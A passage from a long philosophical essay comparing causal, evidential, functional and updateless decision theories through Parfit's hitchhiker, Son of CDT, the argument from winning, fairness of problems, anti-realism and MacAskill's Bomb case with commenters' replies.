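The word "correct" is also ambiguous. Someone who calls a decision theory correct may mean that it identifies the rational act at the moment of choice, that it describes a good disposition (a settled tendency to act in certain ways), or that it would be a good design for an agent yet to be built.

### Acts, dispositions and designs

One person can answer these questions differently, as Parfit's hitchhiker shows. A causal theorist might say:

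- Act: the agent should not pay the driver once she is safely in the city.
- Disposition: it would still be good for her to be someone who pays, because the driver would then probably rescue her.
- Design: an engineer who wants to send a robot across this desert could build one that follows CDT but values keeping its word. If breaking a promise is as bad for the robot as losing $1,500, CDT tells it to pay, and the driver will probably see that it intends to.

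Schwarz suggests designs of this kind in *On Functional Decision Theory*, his commentary on the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares. A prisoner who cares as much about her clone's sentence as about her own will stay silent under CDT. A man too proud to pay a blackmailer will refuse under CDT, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. To build an agent that succeeds in a world like ours, Schwarz would make it follow CDT and care what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations almost never arise. An engineer can choose what a robot wants, but the hitchhiker has to take her own desires as given, so the best design for the robot may differ from the best disposition for the hitchhiker.

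These answers are consistent with each other. Moral philosophers make a similar distinction between a criterion of rightness, which determines which acts are right, and a decision procedure, which people use to decide. A utilitarian can believe that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, but advise people not to calculate happiness constantly because she believes that those who do produce less of it. Similarly, CDT could be the true criterion of rational action even if agents would do better by deciding another way.

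It also matters whether the agent still has a choice to make. Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit herself before the prediction to taking one box should do so. But he means a strong kind of commitment, which turns her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making a decision. The hitchhiker who arrives in the city without having bound herself still has to decide whether to pay, and her earlier reason for wanting to be bound isn't obviously a reason to pay now.

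Yudkowsky and Soares reject this separation between a good disposition and a rational act. They think a correct decision theory should recommend its own use, but CDT recommends that agents stop using it in future dilemmas if they can. In their view, this makes CDT useful for identifying its own flaws but a poor candidate for the true theory of rational choice.

Self-endorsement conflicts with another attractive requirement, which the philosopher William MacAskill defends under the name Guaranteed Payoffs. It says that an agent who is certain what each option yields should take the one that yields the most. In the city, the hitchhiker is certain that paying leaves her $1,000 poorer, so any theory that respects Guaranteed Payoffs implies that she should refuse. But by that theory's own standard, she would do far better in the desert if she were going to ignore it once she reached the city.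 So no theory can satisfy both requirements in this case. Supporters of FDT give up Guaranteed Payoffs, while causal theorists give up self-endorsement.

### Whether the two sides are asking the same question

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has reportedly suggested that much of the dispute is about which question decision theory should answer. He thinks updateless theories are obviously better suited to building AI than causal or evidential decision theory. He also expects most causal theorists to agree that if they could stop doing what they regard as right and become the kind of people they would want to be, they should. On this view, philosophers and AI researchers can both be right, because philosophers want a criterion of rational action and AI researchers want a good way to reason.

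This explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a "normative principle for action" and say that paying the driver in the city is rational. Schwarz considers a man who could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, with no effect on anyone's future behaviour. He thinks the man would be insane not to pay, while FDT says he should refuse, so they disagree about the same act. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other would accept.

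People also agree less about design than Christiano's suggestion implies. Schwarz would start with CDT and adjust the agent's values, while others would change how it makes decisions. And a designer who follows CDT would not build an agent that follows UDT.

### Son of CDT

Suppose a follower of CDT can write the program for a successor, which will then face Newcomb's problem. She wants the successor to end up with as much money as possible. The program she should write depends on how Omega, the predictor, makes its forecast.

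If Omega examines the finished successor, writing a program that takes one box would cause Omega, with 99% probability, to put the million in. Under CDT, she should therefore write that program.

Alternatively, Omega might have examined the designer herself before she wrote anything and predicted what program she would write. No program can then affect what is in the opaque box, so she writes one that takes both boxes.

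The resulting agent is called Son of CDT. It takes one box if the new program causally affects Omega's forecast and both boxes if it doesn't. A CDT agent would take both boxes in either case, and a UDT agent would take one.

Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry on a website of technical explanations, describes the moment when the designer wrote the code as having "magical significance" for the successor. The successor's choice depends on what caused a forecast, not on when it was made. If Omega makes a forecast next year using an old scan of the designer, the successor still takes both boxes. Any agents the successor builds treat the same original moment as special. Similarly, in the hitchhiker's case, a follower of CDT who can rewrite herself before the driver reads her face will become someone who pays, but if her first chance comes in the city, she will not.

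Supporters of UDT regard this as an embarrassment for CDT. Son of CDT will sometimes accept a sure loss, as an updateless agent would, so it lacks a CDT agent's attractive refusal to make things worse. Yet it also forgoes the million when the forecast was made too early for the designer to affect. A causal theorist can reply that the successor is only a tool, and that an odd rule is sensible for a tool if its designer can affect some forecasts and not others. The reply is fair, but it means that asking which agent to build does not avoid the dispute about decision theory, because designers who follow different theories will disagree about which successor does best. It also means that an AI system that started with CDT and could modify itself would not simply turn into a follower of UDT.

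### The argument from winning

The main argument for FDT is that its followers end up with more of what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the argument from utility, and say it gives force to their other arguments about commitment and information. It can be set out as follows:

1. The correct decision theory is the one whose followers get the most utility.
2. In fair problems, followers of FDT get at least as much utility as followers of any other theory.
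3. Therefore, FDT is correct.

The conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise, that only fair problems count.

To support the claim that the correct theory gets the most utility, Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine a beloved daughter. They say everyone should be glad if she follows FDT, because she will get more out of life. They add that it would be strange if parents had to hide decision theory textbooks from their children in case learning the "correct" theory made them do worse. This is a persuasive reason to want the daughter to be disposed to follow FDT. But a causal theorist can share that wish and still think that when she reaches the city, the rational act is to keep her $1,000.

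Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni, who work on AI safety, make a broader objection in *Winning Isn't Enough*. They consider several things "winning" could mean and argue that it is either too vague to select a theory or depends for its meaning on assumptions that need a separate defence.

One test of a correct decision theory is whether it avoids strategies that are certain to leave the agent worse off than some alternative. Arguments of this kind show that an agent risks a sure loss unless she behaves as if she were maximising expected utility for some probabilities and utilities. They do not show which probabilities she should have, or that she must decide by calculating with them. They also can't easily settle a dispute between people who disagree about what counts as an alternative. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT has its own dominance principle, but a causal theorist would not accept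 it in place of the usual one.

"Winning" could also mean doing well in the long run. Agents who can try many strategies, see the results and keep the successful ones will often approach the best achievable performance. But Clifton and DiGiovanni care about decisions that people can make only once and whose full results nobody will observe, such as those that permanently shape the future. The toy-money game raises a related difficulty, since the two-boxer denies that repeated play shows what to do on a single occasion.

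Past success is no better as a measure. Nobody has a record of real decisions against near-perfect predictors. Even where records exist, a method's past success is a reason to trust it only if whatever made it work is still operating, and beliefs about that need their own justification. Using past success to justify those beliefs too leads to an infinite regress.

Lastly, people may say a theory wins when it recommends what already seemed sensible to them. Someone who feels that refusing to pay wins in a blackmail case like the termite letter may object to EDT because it recommends paying. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that this feeling is an intuition about how to act, not an independent measure of how well agents do.

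They conclude that any choice between theories must rest partly on principles that people accept for reasons other than performance. Their examples include Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. One reader objected that people would abandon such principles if they led to false conclusions, so people do accept them for their performance after all. But people already need some standards to recognise a conclusion as false, and Yudkowsky himself has pointed out that defending Occam's razor by its past success is circular.

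This weakens the argument from winning but doesn't make results irrelevant. A supporter of FDT can say openly that rational agents should do well ex ante, and defend that as a principle. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, which covers the family of theories that includes FDT, makes a concession in this direction. It says that followers of these theories end up rich "in a certain sense", and that supporters have other arguments, such as the theories' internal coherence.

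### Each theory by its own measure

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem shows how much a comparison of decision theories depends on how they are scored. Suppose 100 followers of FDT and 100 followers of CDT face it, the predictor is right 99% of the time, and everyone who sees an empty second box takes the $1,000.

| | Followers of FDT | Followers of CDT |
|---|---|---|
| See both boxes full | 99, who get $1,000,000 each | 1, who gets $1,001,000 |
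| See the second box empty | 1, who gets $1,000 | 99, who get $1,000 each |
| Average | $990,010 | $11,000 |

Followers of FDT are far richer on average. But if we compare only people who see the same thing, followers of CDT never do worse, and they get $1,000 more when both boxes are full. Schwarz makes this point about both the transparent boxes and blackmail. He agrees that it can make sense to count an agent's influence on which situations she faces, at least when that influence comes from her own dispositions. But he thinks this is an engineer's question about how to build an agent that will do well over its lifetime.

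Defenders of EDT can also claim that their theory wins. Suppose 90% of smokers and 10% of abstainers in the smoking lesion problem have the lesion. With the payoffs given earlier, abstainers average $892,000 and smokers $109,000. Supporters of FDT reply that abstaining didn't make the abstainers healthier, since whether they had the lesion was already settled. A causal theorist says much the same about people who take one box in Newcomb's problem.

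Supporters of FDT can distinguish the smoking lesion from Newcomb's problem by imagining an experiment that randomly assigns people a decision theory before any predictor examines them, then has them face both problems. Those assigned to EDT have the lesion as often as anyone else and miss the pleasure of smoking. Those assigned to FDT smoke, and usually find the million. This is a good reason to treat the two cases differently. But a causal theorist can propose another experiment, in which a device that the predictor couldn't foresee assigns people to take one box or two at the last moment. Those who take both boxes then do $1,000 better on average. Neither experiment can show that the other is the wrong test of rationality, because the first tests which theory it is good to have, while the second tests which act it is good to do.

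### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their argument that FDT wins to fair problems because they accept that no theory does best everywhere. A mind reader could give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT, or punish everyone who follows FDT. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", under which agents choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could reward only its followers, but that would not show that alphabetical order is a good basis for decisions.

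Causal theorists have said that Newcomb's problem is rigged in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the reward doesn't depend on how anyone reaches a decision. Someone who takes one box because of FDT, EDT or a fondness for single boxes gets the same reward, as long as the predictor can predict the choice. Informally, they call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They say they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

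Parfit's hitchhiker makes this reply more convincing than Newcomb's problem does. As Arbital points out, the driver's conduct is easy to understand as self-interest, unlike that of an alien who hands out boxes. She wants $1,000, so she avoids passengers who won't pay, and it would be odd to accuse her of rewarding irrationality for that.

But Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a gap in the definition of fairness. Suppose someone keeps a copy of one follower of FDT and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. She always loses, while followers of other theories may escape. The problem seems unfair to her, yet it meets the definition because the outcome depends only on what each person does. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to compare her result with that of a follower of CDT who must act differently from a copy of himself to avoid punishment. They know of no general way to turn a problem that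 is unfair to one theory into an equivalent problem for another.

Schwarz also thinks that some cases count against FDT even though nobody in them punishes its followers. In one, a follower of FDT has a child, even though this will make his life miserable, because his own father probably faced the same choice and used the same theory. A supporter who wanted to dismiss this case as unfair would need a precise definition of unfairness that covers it but not Newcomb's problem.

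Even if someone finds such a definition, fair problems will have to include ones that reward whole policies, because what the agent receives in the transparent boxes depends partly on what she would have done if she had seen something else. Suppose we score each theory by the average payoff its followers can expect before they observe anything. A theory then cannot lose if it tells agents with accurate beliefs to follow the policy with the highest average payoff. UDT 1.1 says almost exactly that, so it comes close to winning by definition. Anyone who doubts that we should judge acts by policies will doubt this scoring method for the same reason.

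### The view that no theory is best

Some people conclude from this that there is no fact about which decision theory is best. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* compares the debate to an argument about the best programming language, as opposed to one about the chemical structure of benzene. It seems easy to say what "best" means here, because one theory is better than another if its choices lead to better outcomes. But a real agent does whatever its programming and the laws of physics dictate. To compare its choices, we have to imagine something going differently, and we can imagine that in several ways. The essay lists eight, of which these four show how the results can change:

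| What the comparison imagines | What does best in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|
| A miracle overrides the agent's programming at the moment of choice | Taking both boxes |
| Nothing changes, and we compare agents who in fact choose differently | Taking one box |
| A miracle changes the programming when the agent comes into existence | Taking one box, if the prediction comes later |
| Different programmers write different agents | Taking one box, if the predictor examines the finished agent |

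Supposing that a miracle changes the agent's choice at the last moment favours CDT, because the miracle breaks the link between the agent and the prediction. Comparing agents who actually chose differently favours EDT almost by definition. Other comparisons on the list separate agents who only act as a theory recommends from agents who apply it, which matters if someone punishes agents for believing the theory. According to the essay, once people agree on one of these comparisons, no philosophical question is left to debate.

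The essay also uses a comic example in which a man is falling from the Empire State Building. As he passes the fifth floor, "Floating Decision Theory" recommends that he float gently to the ground. Floating would have the best outcome, but nobody would count that as a success for the theory, because he can't float. The essay argues that Newcomb's problem likewise treats the agent's choice as free while assuming that it isn't. I think this comparison is weaker than it looks, because nothing prevents the agent from picking up either one box or two.

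The falling man cannot float however much he wants to. If determinism is the worry, it applies to every choice, including ordinary ones where people compare their options without difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that any principled objection to saying an agent controls the output of her decision function would also count against saying a deterministic follower of CDT controls her act.

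The conflict between Guaranteed Payoffs and self-endorsement offers better support for anti-realism. If people's idea of rationality includes both requirements, and no theory can meet both, perhaps nothing fits that idea. But people often respond to such conflicts by dropping one requirement. Someone who discovers that maximising happiness can require torture may stop believing that maximising happiness is always right, and still believe that some acts are right.

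Anti-realists could still argue about which comparison suits a given purpose, such as writing software or deciding how to live. They could argue about which rule scores best by a chosen comparison, which can be a hard mathematical problem. They could also argue about which principles they find most convincing on reflection. Clifton and DiGiovanni say that this last kind of argument doesn't require any fact independent of people's judgements, just as people can reason about ethics without believing in such facts.

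One reader of *Decision Theory Anti-realism* replied that the history of chemistry should make anti-realists cautious. Before modern chemistry, cooks, metalworkers and alchemists thought about materials in different ways, and it might have seemed that none was best. Then chemists found concepts that were far more accurate and useful than any of these. Probability theory and game theory have already improved the study of decisions, and further discoveries may do the same. Another reader answered that the comparison works only if the aim is to make useful agents. Chemists and engineers can test their ideas by how useful they are, but a philosopher who asks whether paying in the city is rational may not accept that test.

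### Four claims of rising strength

"FDT is correct" is therefore more than one claim, and evidence for a modest version may do little for a bold one.

The most modest claim is that CDT gives bad advice in some cases. The deterministic twins, Ahmed's bet on the past and a case called Death in Damascus all support it. In the last, a man must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, a perfect predictor, will be waiting in whichever city he chooses. Surviving is worth $1,000,000 to him, and staying is worth an extra $1,000. Let p be his probability that Death is in Damascus. Under CDT, staying is worth $1,000,000 × (1 − p) + $1,000 and fleeing is worth $1,000,000 × p. In a version of CDT that Joyce defends, the man deliberates until the two values are equal, at $500,500 each, when p = 0.5005.

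Now someone offers him, for $1, a random coin that Death cannot predict. Tossing it to choose a city would give him a 50% chance of survival. Under CDT, the toss is also worth $500,500, so he won't pay the dollar, even though he knows he will certainly die without the coin. Yudkowsky and Soares call this wildly irrational, and it is hard to disagree. Ahmed adds a puzzle about sequences of choices, which Schwarz discusses in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*. The simplest argument for taking both boxes is that nobody should choose an act she knows will leave her worse off than some identifiable alternative. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences, and CDT appears to violate it for sequences. None of these cases shows that FDT is right; a follower of EDT, for example, would also buy the coin.

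The claim that designers should build agents that keep to good policies needs a different argument. Causal theorists can accept this claim for any prediction that the design will affect, even if they deny that CDT ever gives bad advice about acts. It needs qualifying, because a designer might get the same behaviour by changing the agent's values, and an agent in a hostile environment might do better with some other design. With those qualifications, it is probably the least controversial of the four claims.

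A much bolder claim is that following such a policy is rational even when the agent knows it will leave her worse off. Causal theorists deny this about the hitchhiker in the city, and MacAskill's Bomb case tests it with far higher stakes. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the claim by arguing that a rational agent should never expect free information to make her worse off. A follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold before facing the transparent boxes, because if she couldn't see whether the million was there, she would take one box and probably get it. A follower of FDT has no use for the blindfold. A causal theorist can answer that the information does no harm in itself, and that the agent loses out because a predictor responds to how she would use it. To show that accepting a known loss is rational, a supporter still has to argue that the best policy determines which act is rational.

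The strongest claim is that FDT or UDT is correct as written. It requires everything that the argument about known losses requires, plus a sound account of subjunctive dependence or "mathematical intuition", the right prior, and the right choice between selecting acts and selecting policies. Someone who would pay the driver in the city could reject all of that and follow updateless EDT, or believe that nobody has yet written down the right theory.

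## Cases where the theories recommend a known loss

A hitchhiker who follows FDT knowingly gives up $1,000 once she is safe. Critics have built cases with the same structure in which the agent gives up far more, and in the best-known case the agent burns to death to save $100.

### MacAskill's Bomb

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated her to predict which box she would take. It put a bomb in Left if it predicted that she would take Right, and otherwise put nothing there. Its error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The predictor left a note saying that it predicted Right and put the bomb in Left.

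MacAskill also removes the ordinary reasons for sticking to a policy when it leads to a loss. The agent is the last person in the universe, she has a happy life, and she knows that nobody will ever predict her actions again. CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100.

Now compare the two policies ex ante. Let D be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for her as burning to death. Her expected losses are

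- Take Left on seeing a bomb: 10⁻²⁴ × D
- Take Right on seeing a bomb: almost exactly $100

An agent who would take Left finds a bomb there only if the predictor errs, while an agent who would take Right nearly always finds one and pays $100 to avoid it. Left is therefore the better policy unless D is more than $10²⁶, roughly the world's economic output for a trillion years. She can't plausibly claim that her death is that bad, because she should then refuse $100 to accept a one in a trillion trillion risk of death, and people run much larger risks whenever they cross a road.

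Once she can see the bomb, her losses are

- Take Left: D
- Take Right: $100

FDT and UDT 1.1 still recommend Left, because her output on seeing a bomb is also the simulation's output. Updateless EDT also recommends Left, so someone who gives up FDT's account of logical dependence but remains updateless still faces the same problem.

The conflict depends on what the simulated agent sees, which MacAskill doesn't specify. Dai noted in a comment on MacAskill's essay that if the simulated agent sees an empty Left box, she will take it, as anyone would. A real agent who finds a bomb then knows that the predictor has made its rare mistake. Her response to the bomb didn't affect the prediction, so UDT recommends Right. MacAskill's argument works only if the simulated agent sees a bomb too.

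Guaranteed Payoffs is the principle that MacAskill thinks FDT violates here. The conflict can be derived as follows:

1. The agent is certain that Left means death and that Right costs $100.
2. According to Guaranteed Payoffs, she should therefore take Right, the better of the two.
3. According to FDT, she should take Left, because that output does best on average across the cases where she sees a bomb and the cases where she doesn't.

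Any theory that lets possibilities the agent has ruled out change her choice will violate the principle in some case. One might object that nobody should be completely certain of anything they observe. MacAskill answers that a similar principle could cover near-certainty, and a simple calculation supports this answer. If D is $10 million, a follower of CDT should pay the $100 as long as she thinks the bomb has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being real.

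With D at $10 million, FDT recommends Left only if the predictor errs less than about once in 100,000 cases, and any doubt the agent started with about the predictor's powers counts towards that error rate. In any realistic case, then, a follower of FDT would pay rather than take Left. This makes the recommendation less alarming in practice, but a correct theory should also give the right answer in the imaginary case.

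### What other cases add

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the known loss is small and common, since nearly every follower of FDT leaves $1,000 behind. Schwarz's version in *On Functional Decision Theory* includes a loss more like the one in Bomb. A follower of FDT who sees that the second box is empty still takes only that box and gets nothing, because agents who would do this usually find $1 million in it.

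Schwarz's case of the man who could escape ruin by paying $1 replaces the alien predictor with a human blackmailer. Schwarz objects that "not being blackmailed isn't on the table." A reader replied that FDT recommends paying if the blackmailer is unreliable enough. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer less than about once in a million cases, and no actual blackmailer is that accurate. Schwarz answered that he needs only a possible blackmailer. That is enough to show that the theories disagree, but it makes the example less realistic than it first seems.

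In a stranger case of his, a man has a child because his father probably followed FDT. The child will make the man miserable, but if FDT recommended against having children, he might never have existed, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. If a good life has a value of 100, a miserable one 10 and nonexistence 0, having the child is worth 10. Not having it is worth 100 × (1 − q), where q is the probability that his father's choice depended on the same output as his own. FDT therefore recommends having the child if q is above 0.9.

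The benefit in this case comes from his father's having used the same theory, not from anyone predicting him. He also knows that he exists, so he accepts a miserable life to secure something he already has. One reader objected that the story is impossible, because if every father in the line had faced the same choice, the line could never have begun. Schwarz replied that the man needs only some evidence about his father, and that this evidence might be wrong. This seems right, but it makes the case depend on how strong the evidence is.

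In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) gives an example in which the loss is both terrible and common. A predictor puts everyone to sleep and simulates each person to see whether, thirty years after waking, they would painfully cut off a leg for no benefit. The predictor is 99.9% accurate and wakes only those it predicts would do so. FDT recommends cutting off the leg, even though the agent has already been awake for thirty years.

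| Case | Known loss under FDT | How often followers of FDT face it | What the policy secures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | Death, to avoid paying $100 | Once in a trillion trillion cases | $100 |
| Transparent boxes, both full | $1,000 | 99% of the time | Usually $1,000,000 |
| Blackmail | Ruin, to avoid paying $1 | Only when the blackmailer misjudges them | Usually, no blackmail |
| Procreation | A miserable life | Whenever the choice arises | A better chance of existing |
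| The leg | A leg | 99.9% of the time | Usually, waking up |

### The reply that the bomb is almost never there

Abram Demski, who defends updateless theories, doesn't find FDT's advice in Bomb bizarre. In his comments on MacAskill's essay, he compares the critic to a gambler who accepts a bet at excellent odds, loses, and then says accepting it was irrational. Another commenter, Vaniver, compares the critic to someone who calls the passengers on a crashed plane foolish for boarding it.

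Demski holds that a decision problem should come with some account of how agents get into it, and that we should then judge a policy by how well it does across everything that could have happened to those agents. Bomb includes such an account, because MacAskill states the predictor's error rate. By that standard, taking Left is better in all but one of a trillion trillion cases.

MacAskill objects that judging choices by an agent's original beliefs would lead to absurd recommendations. Suppose an agent expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tasted both and preferred hummus. MacAskill thinks this standard would have her order avocado. Demski answers that even by her original beliefs, the best policy is to order whichever she turns out to like more. Demski is right, for the same reason that an updateless agent could learn from the balls drawn from Dai's urn.

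The gambler and the plane are less convincing as analogies because the gambler has already lost and the passengers can no longer get off, whereas the agent in Bomb still has a choice. She is more like a passenger on a falling plane who can buy a parachute for $100. Boarding was a reasonable risk, but nobody would give that as a reason for him to go without the parachute. A defender of FDT can reply that the cases differ because the crash did not depend on a prediction of whether he would buy one. But that defence relies on the prediction, so the rarity of the bomb is irrelevant to it.

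Vaniver has a better example. A predictor offers a bet on a fair coin, its $2 against the agent's $1. If she loses, she can back out without penalty. If she wins, the predictor pays only if it predicts that she would have paid had she lost. An agent who would pay expects to gain

0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50

An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs would back out after losing, so she doesn't get paid when she wins. The example shows that following the principle can leave an agent worse off even when nothing terrible is at stake. A causal theorist can accept that result, or say that most people would pay because they value honesty.

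Another commenter suspected that Bomb exploits people's poor reasoning about tiny chances of horrible outcomes. He suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. If it errs once in a thousand cases, taking Left costs $1 on average and taking Right costs $99.90. But an agent who sees that Left carries the fine still loses $900 more by taking it than by taking Right. Her choice of Left may be easier to defend when the outcome is less horrible, but it violates Guaranteed Payoffs just as clearly.

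The ex ante comparison also depends on which predictors the agent should expect. In a case that Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon works out what each person would do in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, then puts a million in the opaque box only for those who would take both. People disposed to take one box do worse. Schwarz sees no reason to think this demon less likely than Newcomb's predictor. A follower of FDT who knew she might meet either would have to weigh both possibilities before choosing a policy. This undermines any general claim that people disposed to take Left do better, but not the ex ante calculation in Bomb, where the agent knows which predictor she faces.

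### The reply that the agent may be the simulation

Another reply is that the agent may not know she is facing a real bomb. If the predictor simulated her reading the note, the simulated agent had the same experience as the real one. Stuart Armstrong, another commenter on MacAskill's essay, concludes that she should take Left because she is almost certainly the simulation.

His conclusion follows for an agent who knows she would take Left. Her simulation always sees a bomb, while the real agent sees one only if the predictor errs, so if she sees a bomb, she should be almost certain that she is the simulation. If she is, taking Left causes the predictor to leave the real Left box empty, which saves the real agent $100. Even a follower of CDT would therefore take Left, provided she cares about the real agent.

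But this reply helps only an agent who already expects to take Left. If she expects to take Right, both she and her simulation will see a bomb, so she might assign a probability of one half to being the simulation. Taking Left would then give her an even chance of saving $100 or burning to death, and she should obviously take Right. Each choice looks sensible to an agent who already expects to make it, so the reply can't show that someone inclined towards Right is making a mistake.

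Bentham's Bulldog makes two further objections. First, we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so a conscious agent knows she is real. Second, decision theorists usually assume that agents are self-interested, and a self-interested simulated agent has no reason to care whether a real one saves $100.

One commenter answered that if the agent can detect her own consciousness and the simulation can't do the same, they could choose differently, which would make the simulation a poor basis for a prediction. This objection is fair if the agent uses her consciousness to decide, but it doesn't rule out a predictor that infers her choice without creating anything that could wonder whether it was real. Armstrong accepts that if the predictor didn't simulate her, and she knows that it predicted Right, she should take Right.

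The objection about self-interest is harder to answer, and Dai largely concedes it. He says that UDT assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, without marking one person in each history as "me". An agent who follows it therefore cares equally about all her copies. An ordinary selfish person might reason that if she is the simulation, nothing she does matters to her, and if she is real, taking Left will kill her, so she should take Right. Dai thinks humans plausibly have selfish values of this kind, and that a version of Bomb therefore counts against UDT as a theory for humans. He doesn't think it counts against UDT as a theory for AI systems, since their designers don't need to give them such values.

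Another reader pointed out that before opening her eyes, the selfish person would want to bind herself to take Left. Dai agreed, but said she could reply that she never did, and that taking Right is now rational given her values. He was not sure how to answer her.

A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay showed that selfishness creates a conflict over time even without a predictor. Someone who is about to be copied knows that one copy will choose between one scoop of ice cream for himself and two scoops for the other copy. Beforehand, he wants that copy to choose the two scoops, because he could turn out to be either of them. Afterwards, the copy who chooses wants the single scoop. Supporters of UDT can blame selfish values for the conflict, but a theory of rational choice is supposed to help even selfish agents get what they want.

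### The reply that choosing Left makes the bad outcome inconsistent

Soares has argued that all decision-making power comes from the ability to "induce contradictions". An agent who reliably takes the best available option makes it contradictory to suppose that she takes a worse one. If she would take Left and the predictor never errs, it is contradictory to suppose that she finds a bomb there. On this view, she should choose so that the bad situation cannot arise, rather than take it for granted.

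This defence is strong if the predictor is perfect. No one who follows FDT ever burns, and those who would take Right lose $100 every time. Anyone who sees a bomb can infer that she will take Right, whatever theory she claims to follow.

MacAskill's predictor, however, errs once in a trillion trillion cases, which is enough to make the situation possible. Schwarz also said that he intended the predictors in all his cases to be fallible. Choosing Left then makes the bomb improbable but still consistent with everything the agent knows. Some defenders accept this and say that the purpose of decisions is to make bad outcomes unlikely. That is a reasonable view of policies, but it leaves the problem of what an agent should do when the unlikely outcome has already happened.

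Commenters on Bentham's Bulldog's essay also said that he had assumed CDT by asking what taking Left achieves "at this point". They argued that the same reasoning would favour taking both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. But a follower of EDT can object to taking Left without assuming CDT. In Newcomb's problem, taking only the closed, opaque box is evidence that it contains a million, whereas Left is open and has a bomb in it, so taking it is evidence only that she will die.

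### Keeping faith with a past self

An essay from July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, tries to defend the same behaviour without calling it rational. Most people accept that an agent who can bind herself in advance to refuse blackmail or pay the driver should do so. The essay starts from there and argues that she could also make a very general commitment to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to earlier. An agent who keeps this commitment acts as a follower of FDT would. She can take Left out of loyalty to her past self while admitting that it is the worse option.

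The behaviour is easier to imagine as keeping an earlier commitment. People do get up early because they resolved to the night before, and some would find it dishonourable to drop a promise when keeping it would leave them worse off. The essay leaves open whether anyone could keep such a commitment if it meant burning to death. One reader said he would pay a few hundred dollars to honour a past commitment but would not die for it.

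Accepting this view also means giving up the claim that separated supporters of FDT from causal theorists. MacAskill already distinguishes good dispositions from rational acts, and proposes using CDT to assess each, which he calls "global" CDT. Dai had a related objection to the reframing. He doesn't want to concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational while there is still hope of a simpler account, on which they should always do what is rational.

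Applying commitment theory to Bomb raises a further difficulty, because the predictor is long dead. If it made its forecast before the agent made her commitment, then committing to take Left did nothing to keep the bomb out of the box. A causal theorist would say that she never had a reason to make that commitment. It looks worthwhile only if she judges commitments by what they are evidence for, or by logical dependence, which brings back much of the original dispute. The essay acknowledges that commitment theory still needs a separate account of how to evaluate commitments. It also says that, for humans, hardly any predictions come early enough and are detailed enough for this to matter. That may be true in practice, but it doesn't help with a case that stipulates such a prediction.

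A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's blog raised a similar problem for the claim that followers of CDT are worse off because nobody can trust them. These comparisons often let an agent decide to follow FDT from now on, but assume that a follower of CDT cannot bind herself. If deciding to follow FDT does bind her, CDT would recommend that decision whenever it has good effects.

*Decision theory and metaphysics*, the series to which the essay belongs, doesn't treat the reframing as the whole truth. It argues that this style of decision theory ultimately needs metaphysical commitments, which it defends. In the discussion of the essay, its author also rejected the idea that supporters can simply say a follower of FDT would never be in Bomb. They still have to explain what she should do if she is there, and why.

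### What rejecting Left means for the hitchhiker

Someone who rejects Left because of Guaranteed Payoffs must also say that the hitchhiker should refuse to pay. Several of MacAskill's commenters took this as a reason to reject his principle.

MacAskill's position is nevertheless stable, because he can say that it is good to be disposed to pay the driver but irrational to actually pay. A follower of EDT can say the same, and can also take one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem and cooperate with a deterministic twin. But neither can say that it is rational for the hitchhiker to pay after she arrives, if nothing binds her to do so and she cares only about her own money and survival.

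Many people will want to say that and still refuse to burn. They might limit the losses they will accept for the sake of a policy. But the ex ante calculation already includes the size of the loss, and it makes taking Left a much smaller sacrifice than paying the driver: with D at $10 million, taking Left costs $10⁻¹⁷ on average. A limit on what the agent will suffer once she is in the situation therefore needs some other justification.

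They might instead say that an agent should accept a loss in return for benefits she has actually received. The driver has saved the hitchhiker, whereas the predictor has given the woman facing the bomb nothing. This rule separates the two cases and fits the common feeling that refusing to pay the driver would be ungrateful. It also implies that people should pay blackmailers, since a victim of blackmail has received no benefit from being someone who refuses. But it recommends leaving the $1,000 in the transparent boxes and, more awkwardly, cutting off the leg, because the agent has received thirty years of life for being willing to do it. Someone could add that the benefactor must have a good reason for wanting something in return, as the driver does. With that condition, the rule is closer to an ethic of gratitude than to a theory of how to get what one wants, and it satisfies neither Guaranteed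 Payoffs nor the ex ante standard.

A middle position is therefore possible, but nobody in these exchanges has offered a principle for it that covers the cases without relying on moral intuitions. Without such a principle, the choice depends on which judgement a person is more willing to give up. If someone is more confident that the last person in the universe should pay $100 to stay alive than that a rescued hitchhiker should pay her driver, they have good reason to reject both FDT and UDT, at least as theories of rational action.

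## Whether functional decision theory is defined well enough to give answers

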